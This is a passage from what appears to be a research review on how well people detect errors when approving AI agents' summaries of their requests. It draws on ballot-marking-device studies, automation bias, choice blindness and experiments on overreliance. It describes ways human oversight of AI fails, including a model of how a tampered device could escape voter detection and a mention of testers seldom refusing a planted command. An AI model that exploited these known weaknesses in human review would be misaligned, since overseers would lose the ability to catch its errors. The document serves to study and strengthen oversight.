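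Kortum and colleagues conclude that no intrinsic limitation makes voters bad at spotting errors, and that the remaining problem is getting them to check. That goes a little too far, because every participant had a slate. The researchers say this almost certainly helped, since nobody had to remember a choice. Nobody has shown that voters can do nearly as well from memory, and the library results give some reason to doubt it. Almost everyone there who heard the statement about the official record looked at the printout, but without a slate only 16 per cent reported the error.

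If the message the office manager typed is still on her screen, she can check the summary against it, much as a voter checks a ballot against a slate. The message helps only if she rereads it, and it won't help her notice that she forgot to mention the finance team.

### Protecting one person and exposing a fault

Security researchers also want to know whether anyone would detect a tampered ballot-marking device. Stark and Xie, who wrote *Testing Cannot Tell Whether Ballot-Marking Devices Alter Election Outcomes* (2019), are among the critics who consider the devices an unacceptable risk. If testing cannot show whether a device changed the outcome, the evidence has to come from voters who notice that their ballots are wrong. The number of voters who would have to notice depends on how close the election is and how many complaints it takes before officials act.

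Bernhard and colleagues work this out with a simple model. Suppose *n* people vote and the reported winner leads by a fraction *m* of the votes. Moving one vote from one candidate to the other changes the gap by two, so an attacker must get *nm*/2 altered ballots into the count to change the result. If voters detect and correct a fraction *d* of the misprints, the attacker has to misprint more ballots to make up for it, *nm*/(2(1 − *d*)) in all. The fraction of all voters who complain is then at least

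*a* = *md* / (2(1 − *d*))

In an election with a margin of 0.5 per cent, an attack just large enough to change the result would lead fewer than one voter in 5,000 to complain at the unprompted detection rate of 6.6 per cent. At the 86 per cent reached with a slate and a question, about one in 67 would complain. Complaints rise faster than the detection rate because each corrected ballot produces a complaint and forces the attacker to misprint another ballot.

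Officials cannot act on every complaint, since some voters will be mistaken and a few may be lying. If officials opened an investigation once 0.1 per cent of voters had complained, voters would have to detect at least 29 per cent of misprints to trigger it. If officials reran the election only after 1 per cent had complained, the required detection rate would be over 80 per cent. In the model, the attacker picks voters at random. An attacker who could pick out careless voters would provoke fewer complaints.

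Kortum and colleagues cite a more hopeful view from Wallach, another voting researcher, who argues that if even one voter in a precinct catches an error, officials can isolate the machine and examine it. The disagreement is largely about what a complaint proves. Ballots are secret, so nobody can check what the voter originally chose, and some voters doubt themselves. In the library study, five of the 44 people who mentioned a discrepancy in the exit survey thought they might have caused it.

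A complaint about an intent summary is often easier to verify, because the company that runs the agent may have both the request and the summary. One user reporting a dropped exception could then reveal a fault that affects many others. As an invented example, suppose an agent drops an exception from 50 users' summaries, and each user independently has a 6.6 per cent chance of catching and reporting it. The chance that at least one user reports it is 1 − (1 − 0.066)^50, or about 97 per cent. But on average, about 47 of the 50 would approve the faulty summary and bear the consequences.

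A detection rate can therefore be high enough to expose a systematic fault while giving individual users almost no protection. The company may fix the agent next week, but the manager's designers have already lost their software. And if the agent misread her request because of her particular wording, other people's complaints would not have helped her.

Testers can also find systematic faults without relying on users. Kortum and colleagues recommend live audits, in which officials vote on the machines from a script during the election, so any discrepancy must come from the machine. A company could similarly give its agent requests with known exceptions and check whether the summaries include them.

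### Where ballots and instructions differ

A ballot has a fixed list of contests, each with a few possible answers. A voter with a slate can check it line by line, and any name that differs is an error. An intent summary is supposed to reword the request, so a difference in wording may not be an error. The manager has to decide whether the new wording would change what the agent does, which takes more thought than matching two names.

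The participants in Zheng's experiment had a task more like hers, and even those whose assistant asked no questions named only 38 per cent of the errors. Nobody had warned them to expect errors, so part of the gap between 38 and 98.7 per cent is probably due to the lack of warning rather than the prose. Still, near-perfect detection on ballots is not a reason to expect the same on summaries.

Missing items are a particular worry because a dropped exception leaves nothing on the page to object to. In Everett's experiment, people noticed removed contests about as often as added ones (9 of 27 compared with 8 of 26). But the contests in an election are fairly predictable, so a voter might notice that the race for governor is missing. A sentence about unused licences gives the reader no reason to expect a mention of designers.

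Other differences should make the manager more likely than a voter to notice an error. Her summary is a sentence or two, while the ballots had up to 40 contests, and she has more at stake, since a single vote rarely decides an election. But people vote a few times a year at most, while someone who works with AI agents may approve several summaries a day, most of them correct. None of these ballot studies followed people through repeated checks of that kind.

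## Why reviewers miss errors and which changes help

In the ballot experiments, people found nearly every error when researchers told them to look and gave them a list to check against. Without that help, most people miss errors, and the remedy depends on why they miss them. Some reviewers trust the machine and barely look. Others find checking too much work, or have stopped expecting errors because they rarely see any. People also accept false accounts of their own views, and even a careful reader can overlook an omission.

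### Trusting the machine's version

The psychologists Mosier and Skitka introduced the idea of automation bias in the 1990s, in research that began with aviation. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) linked it to complacency, which is monitoring a system too little because it usually works. They explained both as failures of attention and concluded that both affect experts as well as novices.

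Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which someone follows a machine's wrong output, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine didn't alert them. The office manager who approves a summary that leaves out the design team's exception makes both. She accepts a wrong statement, and she forgets the designers because nothing on the screen mentions them.

Most experiments measure only errors of commission. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public of about the same age. Participants had a few seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI system or a human analyst then gave them advice, which was sometimes wrong, and they could change their answer.

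In the easier rounds, where participants could see everything they needed, the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. Those percentages are low partly because they are calculated over all trials, including those in which the AI was right. The researchers' statistical model gives rates of about 18 per cent for the public and 8 per cent for the cadets when the advice was wrong.

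Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training may explain the difference. That would be encouraging, because Parasuraman and Manzey had concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. But the cadets were also better at the task, identifying 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. The difference the training might explain remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. However, the two groups could differ in other ways, and the public took the survey three years earlier.

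Experts can also be misled by AI in their own field. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. The AI improved their overall performance, but the researchers also found a 7 per cent rate of automation bias, in which an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing the AI's. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. Studies in other medical fields have found automation bias rates of 6 to 11 per cent.

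These rates are lower than the 62 per cent of errors that Zheng's participants failed to name, but they offer limited reassurance because they measure something narrower. Both experiments counted people who had worked out an answer and then gave it up. Someone reading an intent summary may never work out what it should say, and would then have no answer to defend.

### Questions that make people examine a plan

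One remedy is a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that makes reviewers think before they can continue. Medicine and aviation have long used versions of it, such as checklists. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps people review AI plans.

The researchers recruited 214 people online and gave them the same five writing tasks: a short library notice as a warm-up, an analysis of product reviews, a persuasive essay, a set of council minutes to reorganise and a news summary. For each task, participants read a plan of four or six steps and a draft based on it. OpenAI's GPT-4o had produced both in advance. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, which carried over into the draft. One plan had a wrong step, one lacked an essential step, and one included irrelevant steps.

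Participants rated how ready the work was, did whatever their group required, rated it again and wrote feedback for the AI. The researchers promised a bonus for good feedback. The last column of the table comes from a statistical model in the paper's appendix.

| Group | People | What participants did before their final verdict | "Accuracy" in the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| No question | 60 | Pressed a "Proceed" button | 52% |
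| Assumptions | 45 | Picked at least one step of the plan and said what the AI had assumed | 33% |
| What-if | 50 | Picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed | 58% |
| Both | 59 | Answered the assumptions question, then the what-if question | 42% |

The researchers compared the written feedback with their list of seeded errors. They recorded overreliance when a participant accepted a faulty plan or draft, and underreliance when a participant rejected a correct one.

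In the main analysis, the assumptions group had the lowest rate of overreliance and the what-if group the highest. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.008 after correction for multiple comparisons) but small, with a Cramér's V, which measures the strength of an association from 0 to 1, of 0.19. The assumptions group also judged more accurately than the what-if group across all five tasks (V = 0.12). No comparison of underreliance was significant.

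However, neither group differed significantly in overreliance from the people who only pressed "Proceed". The paper concludes that the assumptions question was the most effective at reducing overreliance, but its main analysis shows only that this question worked better than the what-if question, which may have slightly increased overreliance.

The statistics also have a problem. The effect size implies that the test treated 285 verdicts, three from each of 95 people, as independent. One person's verdicts tend to resemble each other, so the result looks more certain than it is. The analysis in the appendix accounts for this, and for differences between tasks and personalities, but in that analysis the assumptions group was the least accurate.

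The most likely explanation is that the model's outcome was reversed, so that its "accuracy" is really the rate of mistakes. That reading restores the order of the groups in the main analysis. It would also explain why people appear more accurate on faulty tasks in the model but less accurate in the raw results. The assumptions question would then have cut mistakes substantially, from 52 per cent with no question to 33 per cent. But the paper does not mention a reversal, and it gives two very different p-values for this comparison, 0.002 and 0.33. Until the researchers resolve this, readers can't be confident that the question works better than an ordinary approval button.

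Participants' preferences were a poor guide to what worked. People who answered both questions rated them more helpful than either single-question group rated theirs, but they did not rely on faulty work significantly less than any other group. Helpfulness ratings for the what-if and assumptions questions did not differ significantly, so Ghosh and colleagues' report that users found the what-if question more helpful is only weak evidence of a mismatch between preference and effectiveness. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried both, six preferred the assumptions question and four the what-if question.

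The interviews give some idea of how the questions work. Five of the 12 people had paid more attention to the draft than to the plan. The questions prompted them to return to individual steps and often to the source material. One participant had skimmed a draft without knowing where to begin. When asked about assumptions, they returned to one step and realised that it relied on information nobody had supplied.

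That kind of question would suit a summary that has dropped an exception. If the manager had to state the assumption behind "cancel all software licences unused for 90 days", she might answer that every team should be treated alike, and then remember the exception for the designers. However, in Ghosh's study GPT-4o wrote the multiple-choice options, though participants could also write their own answers. An agent that had lost the exception might offer only options that ignore it. Ghosh's participants could also look for the problem in a finished draft, whereas the manager has only the summary.

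### The effort of checking

Someone who approves a summary without checking it may have decided that the check isn't worth the trouble. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) treats overreliance as this kind of choice, in which people weigh the advantages and drawbacks of engaging with a task against those of relying on the AI. Across five studies, 731 people worked through mazes with a simulated AI helper. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the AI's explanation and the money at stake all affected how much people overrelied on the AI.

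Earlier research often found that explanations did not reduce overreliance. The maze studies suggest that an explanation helps only if using it is easier than solving the problem unaided, which would explain why results vary. So a short statement the manager can compare with her request may help her more than a long account of why the agent chose its plan.

The same reasoning gives a rough rule for when checking saves time. Let *p* be the prevalence of errors, *d* the chance that a check catches one, *L* the time that a missed error costs, and *c* the time the check takes. Checking saves time on average if

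*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose 5 per cent of summaries are wrong, a check catches 70 per cent of errors, and fixing a missed error takes two hours. It is then worth spending up to 4.2 minutes on each check. If the agent improves and only 0.5 per cent are wrong, that limit falls to about 25 seconds. The manager could reasonably read less carefully as the agent gets better, which would make each remaining error more likely to get through.

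The rule also shows how her interests can differ from the company's. If the designers lose a day's work while she loses ten minutes apologising, the check is worth far more to the company than to her.

Correcting an error also takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, and people with more favourable views of AI also corrected fewer. So a reviewer can see an error and still let it pass. Letting the manager type "except the design team" into the summary, instead of rejecting it and starting again, should help, though the experiment did not involve summaries of people's own requests.

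Asking for approval less often, at better-chosen moments, would also reduce the work. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) worked out when an agent should pause during a long task. They first watched eight people supervise existing agents. These people repeatedly looked at the result, traced any error to its source, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid the later steps.

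The researchers turned this into a calculation of expected time. If the user has verified everything up to step *i* and the next check comes after step *j*, the expected time to finish the task is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + *P*(no error) × *T*\*(*j*) + Σ *P*(first error at *m*) × [*D* + *K* + *R* + *T*\*(*m* − 1)]

*C* is the time to confirm the result. *D*, *K* and *R* are the times to trace an error, correct it and redo the affected steps. *T*\* is the shortest expected time to finish the task from a verified step. The sum covers every step between *i* and *j* where the first error could occur. A program works backwards from the end of the task to find the checks that give the lowest total.

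Long gaps between confirmations reduce the number needed, but an early error can then spoil more of the work. If each step has a 90 per cent chance of going right, ten steps have only a 35 per cent chance (0.9^10) of all going right.

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people supervising a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Participants averaged 229 seconds per task with the scheduled checks and 265 seconds when they checked only at the end, a saving of 13.5 per cent. Thirty-nine of the 48 preferred the scheduled checks. The checks reduced the time by about 29 per cent when the error came early and about 2 per cent when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5 per cent when the error came late.

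A misread request is the earliest possible error, so these results support asking for approval before the agent starts. The researchers measured time, so the results do not show that people catch more errors this way. The researchers also assumed in their model that anyone who checks the work can tell whether it is right. In the initial study, however, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials, although in three of those they could see that something had gone wrong.

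Adding checks could even lower the detection rate if people tire of them, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment may have done over long sessions. A schedule based only on time also doesn't account for mistakes the agent can't fix by redoing the work. The researchers suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems, which would be the right policy for an action like deleting someone's family photographs.

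### When errors are rare

People also miss errors because they have stopped expecting them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff screen luggage. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when one image in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

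This is called the prevalence effect. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues traced it to a shift in people's criterion, their readiness to answer that nothing is there. Their sensitivity, the ability to tell images with a target from images without one, had not changed. Someone affected this way could still recognise an error but would be quicker to conclude that there isn't one.

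Reading a summary differs from searching an image, so the miss rates do not carry over, but there are signs of a similar effect with automation. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues had 577 people make diagrams with an AI system whose error rate was set at 10, 30 or 50 per cent. People who saw more errors used the system less, though the study did not measure whether they detected the errors.

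The prevalence effect is a reason to distrust the detection rates from most of the AI experiments. Two of the three replies in Zheng's experiment were faulty, as were half of He's plans and three of Ghosh's five. If only one summary in twenty is wrong in daily use, people will probably miss more errors than those participants did. Anthropic's testers, who saw one planted command among many harmless requests, seldom refused it, although their task differed in other ways.

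Most of the remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007 failed. The one that worked interrupted the search with short bursts of practice in which targets were common and people learned at once whether they had been right. When targets became rare again, people kept a better threshold for deciding whether a target was present. A company could give its staff similar practice with faulty summaries, provided the agent never acted on them. The method has good support in visual search, but we can only guess whether it would help people who check summaries.

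### Accepting an altered account of one's own view

The psychologists Johansson and Hall have repeatedly found that people can fail to recognise a false account of what they themselves said. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), they and two colleagues showed people pairs of photographs, asked which face was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. Sometimes they used sleight of hand to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants failed to notice most of these swaps, and many went on to explain why they had preferred a face they had rejected. The researchers call this *choice blindness*.

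Altered survey answers are closer to an intent summary. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked people how strongly they agreed with statements on moral questions. A hidden slip of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements, so that people's ratings expressed the opposite view. When participants read their answers back and discussed them, 69 per cent missed at least one reversal. Many argued coherently for the position they had just opposed.

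*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013) reports a later experiment by Hall and colleagues, run during a Swedish election campaign. They altered people's answers on issues that divided the left and right, and participants detected no more than 22 per cent of the altered answers. The researchers then added up the answers, and 92 per cent of participants accepted the overall score, even though it placed them in the opposing political camp. The score summarised what they had supposedly said, and they had already missed most of the alterations to their answers.

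The manager has some advantages over these participants. She knows that an agent can misunderstand her, while they had no reason to suspect that the paper in their hands had changed. What she wants is also more concrete than an opinion on a moral principle. But she may still miss a difference between the summary and her request, even though she wrote the request herself.

A summary might also change what she believes she wanted. Rosbach's experiment gives an idea of how strongly a machine's answer can pull on a person's own. The usual measure is the weight of advice, where *I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* is the advice and *F* is the final estimate:

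weight of advice = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

The weight given to advice is 0 if a person ignores it and 1 if they adopt it completely. If a pathologist first estimates 40 per cent tumour cells, the AI estimates 60 and the pathologist settles on 50, the weight is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did, and more under time pressure.

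An expert assessing a tumour can sensibly compromise between their own judgement and the AI's, because the AI may have seen something they missed. A manager reviewing an agent's summary of her intent has little reason to do so. The agent may remind her of something she forgot to write, but where its summary contradicts a wish she still holds, she should give it no weight. People may still let such a summary influence them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted their own opinions towards those it suggested.

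The obvious remedy is to show the original request beside the summary, which would help the manager as a written list of choices helped voters. To catch anything she left out of the request, she would need to recall her purpose before reading the summary, perhaps by noting which licences must be kept.

### What is missing from the page

A reader who checks a summary phrase by phrase will find additions and alterations but not omissions. Every phrase in "cancel all software licences unused for 90 days and ask before spending more than $500" has a match in the manager's request. To find the missing exception, the manager must take each part of her request (cancel, 90 days, spare the design team, ask above $500) and look for it in the summary. People probably read the summary first because it is what they have to approve on the screen.

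*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) makes a similar argument about medicine. It predicts that if an AI system working on a narrow task leaves out a finding it would otherwise have reported, the clinician will miss the finding too, because of automation bias. The paper bases this prediction on earlier research on automation and does not test it on clinicians.

Apart from Everett's small comparison of removed and added contests on ballots, there is little direct evidence on how types of error compare. Kahn and colleagues could not measure errors of omission, because participants could change their answer only if they received advice. Rosbach and colleagues counted only correct answers that the AI's estimate had overturned. Ghosh and colleagues left an essential step out of one plan, but did not design the study to compare types of error.

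Fixed headings in the summary, such as "Exceptions", "Spending limit" and "When I will ask you", can make omissions visible. An agent that had missed the exception for the design team would have to write "Exceptions: none", a false statement that the manager can catch by checking what the summary says. The headings have to cover the kind of detail that gets omitted, so they suit routine tasks better than unusual ones.

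Another change is to replace some of the prose with concrete cases. TiCoder does this by asking programmers about particular inputs. Fakhoury and colleagues, who built it, report in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) that it made judging AI-written code less demanding and more accurate. When they simulated users who always answered correctly, the share of problems for which the system's first program was right rose by an average of 46 percentage points within five questions. The simulation shows how informative the answers are, but real users will get some of them wrong.

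For the manager, a case might read, "Cancel the design team's illustration software, last opened 120 days ago?" She sees a consequence she doesn't want and can answer in a second, without having to remember her exception or work out what "all" includes.

Whether cases help reviewers notice an error depends on which ones the agent picks. TiCoder asks about cases where its candidate programs disagree, which works only if at least one program reflects what the user wants. If the agent has lost the exception completely, all its candidate plans will cancel the designers' licences, and there will be no disagreement to ask about.

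Drawing cases from the actual list of affected items avoids this. In an invented example, suppose the agent is about to cancel 60 licences, eight of which belong to designers. Five licences chosen at random would include at least one of the designers' with a probability of

1 − (52 × 51 × 50 × 49 × 48) / (60 × 59 × 58 × 57 × 56) ≈ 52 per cent

Showing ten licences would raise the chance of including a designer's to 79 per cent. Showing one from each team would guarantee that a designer's is included, and would take only six lines in a company with six teams. Software could pick the examples without interpreting the request, so a misreading by the agent would not affect the choice.

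Concrete cases also have drawbacks. Each one takes time, and a user who sees six sensible examples may approve the rest too readily. They also work best when the agent can list what it will act on, which it can't do at the start of a request like "set up a European division".

The table lists the main remedies and how strong the evidence is that each one helps people catch errors. None of the studies tested a remedy on summaries of people's own free-form requests.

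| Cause | Remedy | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting the machine | Ask what a step of the plan assumes | Weak to moderate: it beat another question on AI plans, but its advantage over no question is unclear |
| Effort of checking | Make summaries easy to compare and correct | Moderate: experiments show that effort affects overreliance and correction, but they used mazes and annotation |
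| Effort of repeated checks | Schedule approvals where they save most time | Moderate for saving time; untested for catching errors |
| Rarity of errors | Give short practice sessions with frequent errors and immediate feedback | Good in visual search; untested on summaries |
| Accepting an altered account | Show the original request beside the summary | Moderate: written lists helped voters, especially with a pointed question |
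| Missing conditions | Use fixed headings, including one for exceptions | Untested: it rests on reasoning alone |
| Missing conditions and vague wording | Ask about concrete cases | Promising: it helped in a small study of programmers; untested for everyday requests |

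## Choosing what to measure: understanding, confidence or detection

When a company tests whether one of these remedies works, the result may depend on what it measures. It could ask reviewers questions about the summary, ask how confident they are, watch how they check it, or plant errors and count how many they catch. These measures often give different results. In Zheng's experiment, for example, people were happier with the assistant that asked questions first, but accepted more of its faulty replies.

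Psychologists say that a test has *construct validity* if its scores reflect what it is supposed to measure. Here, the test is supposed to measure whether the reviewer stops a summary that would lead the agent to do something she doesn't want. The office manager could do well on any of the four measures and still approve a wrong summary.

| Measure | What it captures | How the manager could do well and still approve a wrong summary |
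|---|---|---|
| Comprehension questions | Whether she has taken in the wording | She correctly answers "90 days" and "$500" but never thinks of the designers |
| Self-rated understanding or confidence | How sure she feels | The sentence is short and clear, so she gives herself 5 out of 5 |
| Observed checking | What she does before approving | She reopens her message, confirms both numbers and stops |
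| Detection of seeded errors | Whether she identifies a planted mistake | The test contains only wrong numbers, which she catches, but the next real error is a missing exception |

### One comparison short

If a tester asks how many days a licence must be idle before the agent cancels it, the manager can correctly answer 90 without noticing that the summary left out her exception. She has understood the summary but hasn't checked it against what she wanted.

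Comprehension questions test whether she knows what is in *P(s)*, the courses of action that the summary allows. Her approval should depend on whether those courses are also in *U*, the courses she would accept.

Comprehension questions are popular partly because a tester who has never met the manager can write them and mark the answers from the summary alone. To test detection, the tester has to know what the manager wants.

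Psychologists who study reading have long used planted errors to test comprehension. Markman (1977), in *Realizing That You Don't Understand*, gave young schoolchildren instructions for a card game that mentioned a special card without explaining what made it special. Many of the youngest children did not realise anything was missing until they tried to play. In a follow-up study in 1979, older children listened to essays that contradicted themselves. In one essay, fish lived in water too dark for them to see colours but recognised their food by its colour. Even 12-year-olds often thought such essays made sense. Markman pointed out that to catch a contradiction, a child has to remember both statements, work out what they imply and compare them.

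Understanding and detection are easier to separate in the licence summary than in those essays. Nobody can fully understand a text that contradicts itself, so a child who misses the contradiction has failed to understand. The licence summary is coherent, so the manager can understand every word and still miss the error, because it conflicts with something she wrote in her own message or only had in mind.

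### Confidence in missed errors

Adults also overestimate how well they have understood a text. Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The Illusion of Knowing*, told readers to look for contradictions in short texts. The readers often missed them and still rated their understanding highly. Dunlosky and Lipko (2007), in *Metacomprehension*, report an average correlation of only about 0.27 between people's judgements of how well they have understood texts and their test scores.

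*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compared confidence with detection in people overseeing an AI agent. Each of the 36 participants used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had an error that the required automatic checks did not expose. In a billing task, for instance, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The instructions to participants included a warning that the checks covered only basic functions.

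The researchers separate three kinds of oversight. *Perceived oversight* is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked. *Behavioural oversight* is what an observer can see them do, such as reading the code or running their own tests. *Effective oversight* is whether they find and fix the defect.

Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects (39 per cent). In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases (79 per cent), they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved the defect: 4.30 compared with 4.12 in the first half of the session, and 4.22 compared with 3.94 in the second. Between the halves, the researchers showed participants how their programs had done, but their confidence afterwards was no better a guide to whether they had resolved a defect.

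A company that required an average confidence of at least 4 would have passed a scheduling task and failed a task about merging labels, even though more participants resolved the defect in the second. Only one of 12 participants resolved the defect in the scheduling task, where average confidence was 4.08. Half of the 12 resolved the one in the label-merging task, where average confidence was 3.83.

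Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found that confidence was equally uninformative among 86 programmers. An assertion is a line of code stating a condition that a program's result must satisfy. Participants recognised 74 per cent of correct assertions but only 49 per cent of incorrect ones, about the same as tossing a coin. Their confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether or not the assertion was correct and whether or not they had judged it correctly.

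Some assertions came with an explanatory comment in English, and some of these comments left out a condition, much as the licence summary leaves out the design team. One comment required a list to be sorted and to contain only elements found in both of two other lists, but left out the condition that each element could appear only once. Programmers judged assertions less accurately with incomplete comments than with exact ones. They were also more confident with an incomplete comment than with no comment (4.25 compared with 3.99). If intent summaries work the same way, an incomplete summary could make the manager more confident than she would be without one.

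Asking people how thoroughly they checked may be more useful than asking how confident they are. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants rated their thoroughness at an average of 4.14 out of 5 when they had caught a silent defect and 3.49 when they had missed it. Of the sixteen people who caught one defect and missed the other, ten gave the higher rating to the task where they succeeded. But people who generally gave themselves high ratings did not spend more time or run more tests than other people. A company could therefore use these ratings to see whether the manager checks more carefully with a new display than with the old one, but not whether she checks carefully enough.

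### Checking that finds nothing

Recording what people do avoids the problem of self-assessment, but it can be just as misleading. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, participants did more than run the required checks. A company that counted this as checking would report that people checked the agent's work 92 per cent of the time.

Much of this checking could not have revealed the defect. In the billing task, participants could rerun their existing example or ask the agent to review its own code. They could also test a cancelled charge, which is sensible but doesn't involve refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose the error, because the balance should then be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of a defect but didn't realise what it meant.

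| Share of silent-defect tasks in which participants | First half of session | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Did anything beyond the required checks | 92% | 91% |
| Tested something relevant to the requirements | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 31% | 54% |
| Resolved the defect by any route | 28% | 51% |

Participants nearly doubled their success in the second half without checking any more often. Recording only whether they checked would not have shown this improvement.

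Time spent gives some indication of whether people noticed an error. Participants took an average of 10.8 minutes when they recognised a silent defect and 5.8 when they missed it. But anyone who found a defect then had to fix it, which accounts for some of the extra time. The difference was smaller among the programmers Kaufman and colleagues studied, who had nothing to fix. They took an average of 123 seconds when they correctly rejected an assertion and 97 when they wrongly accepted one. Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded eye movements, heart rate and breathing, but none of these reliably distinguished caught defects from missed ones.

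For an intent summary, software could record whether the manager reopened her original message and how long she kept it on the screen, but not which parts she compared. If she looked up only the two numbers, her record might look the same as that of someone who had gone through the message phrase by phrase.

### Did understanding and judgement rise together?

*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both people's understanding of an agent's work and their ability to judge its success in the same sessions. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed finished tasks such as screening CVs and sorting news articles. In half the sessions, they used an ordinary chat window that showed the prompt, the agent's progress and the result. In the other half, they could also open a diagram of the steps the agent had taken. Participants judged whether the agent had completed the task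 successfully, then described what it had done, answered questions about the process and rated their own understanding.

| Measure | Chat only | Chat and diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the process answered correctly | 57% | 82% |
| Agent's main steps recalled | 78% | 94% |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.88 | 4.47 |
| Correct judgement of the result | 7 of 23 sessions (30%) | 15 of 23 sessions (65%) |

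Understanding and judgement both improved when participants had the diagram, but this does not establish that better understanding caused better judgement, or that a comprehension score can predict who will catch an error. The diagram may have improved each separately. In one task, the prompt left out an instruction to list non-fiction books on a third sheet, and the diagram had a visible gap where the third branch should have been. A participant could notice that gap without understanding the rest of the process any better. The researchers do not report whether the participants who answered more questions correctly also judged the results correctly.

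People can understand the steps an agent took and still miss its errors. In a task about customer reviews, the agent was supposed to add only new reviews to a spreadsheet. It read the existing reviews but didn't use them to filter the new ones, so it added everything. None of the five participants with only the chat window caught this, and only two of the six with the diagram did. Someone could list every step in the right order and still not see that the agent never used what it had read. In the CV task, a participant saw three CVs in the folder and three rows in the spreadsheet, one of them marked as a fit, and assumed that the agent had succeeded. In fact, the agent had accepted a fictional place as a location in Europe.

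Comparing sources seems to have mattered more than seeing them. Participants judged correctly in 17 of the 23 sessions in which they compared sources, such as the prompt and the output. When they looked at both the output and the diagram without comparing them, they were right in 4 of 8 sessions. When they looked only at the output, they were right in 1 of 10. Careful people may be more likely to compare sources, but the pattern is what one would expect if checking a summary requires comparing it with another source as well as understanding it.

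Every task that participants reviewed contained an error. Someone who distrusted them all would have scored perfectly, so the diagram may have helped partly by making people more suspicious. The experiment needed some tasks without errors to rule out that possibility.

### Tasks that stand in for the real one

A comprehension test is a *proxy task*, an easier or more convenient task that stands in for the one that matters. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether results from a proxy task carry over to real decisions. They used photographs of meals and a simulated AI system that judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. The system supported each judgement with either pictures of similar meals or a list of ingredients it had recognised.

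In the proxy task, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In the real task, participants made their own decision about each meal, and 65 of them had the AI's recommendation and both kinds of explanation to help them.

| Result | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: correct predictions when the explanation contained an error | 40% | 41% |
| Proxy task: share who preferred this explanation | 62% | 38% |
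| Real task: correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Real task: share who preferred this explanation | 37% | 63% |

A designer who saw only the accuracy figures from the proxy task would have had no reason to prefer one explanation over the other. In the real task, people resisted the AI's errors much better with pictures of similar meals, but they preferred and trusted the lists of ingredients more. They rated their understanding of the AI's recommendations about equally with both, so those ratings would not have revealed the difference in how well people resisted errors either.

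Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the proxy task forced people to study the explanations, because they couldn't predict the AI's answer without them. In the real task, people could just accept the recommendation. Questions about an intent summary also force people to pay attention, so a manager who expects a quiz will probably read the summary more closely than one who just wants the agent to start. The same contrast appeared in the ballot experiments between voters whose job was to find errors and voters who simply wanted to vote.

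Even asking people to think aloud may change how they review. When 11 participants described their reasoning while making the real decisions, their preferences looked like those from the proxy task. The researchers suspect that talking made the participants think harder. Think-aloud sessions are therefore useful for learning how people check a summary, but they give a poor estimate of how often people check.

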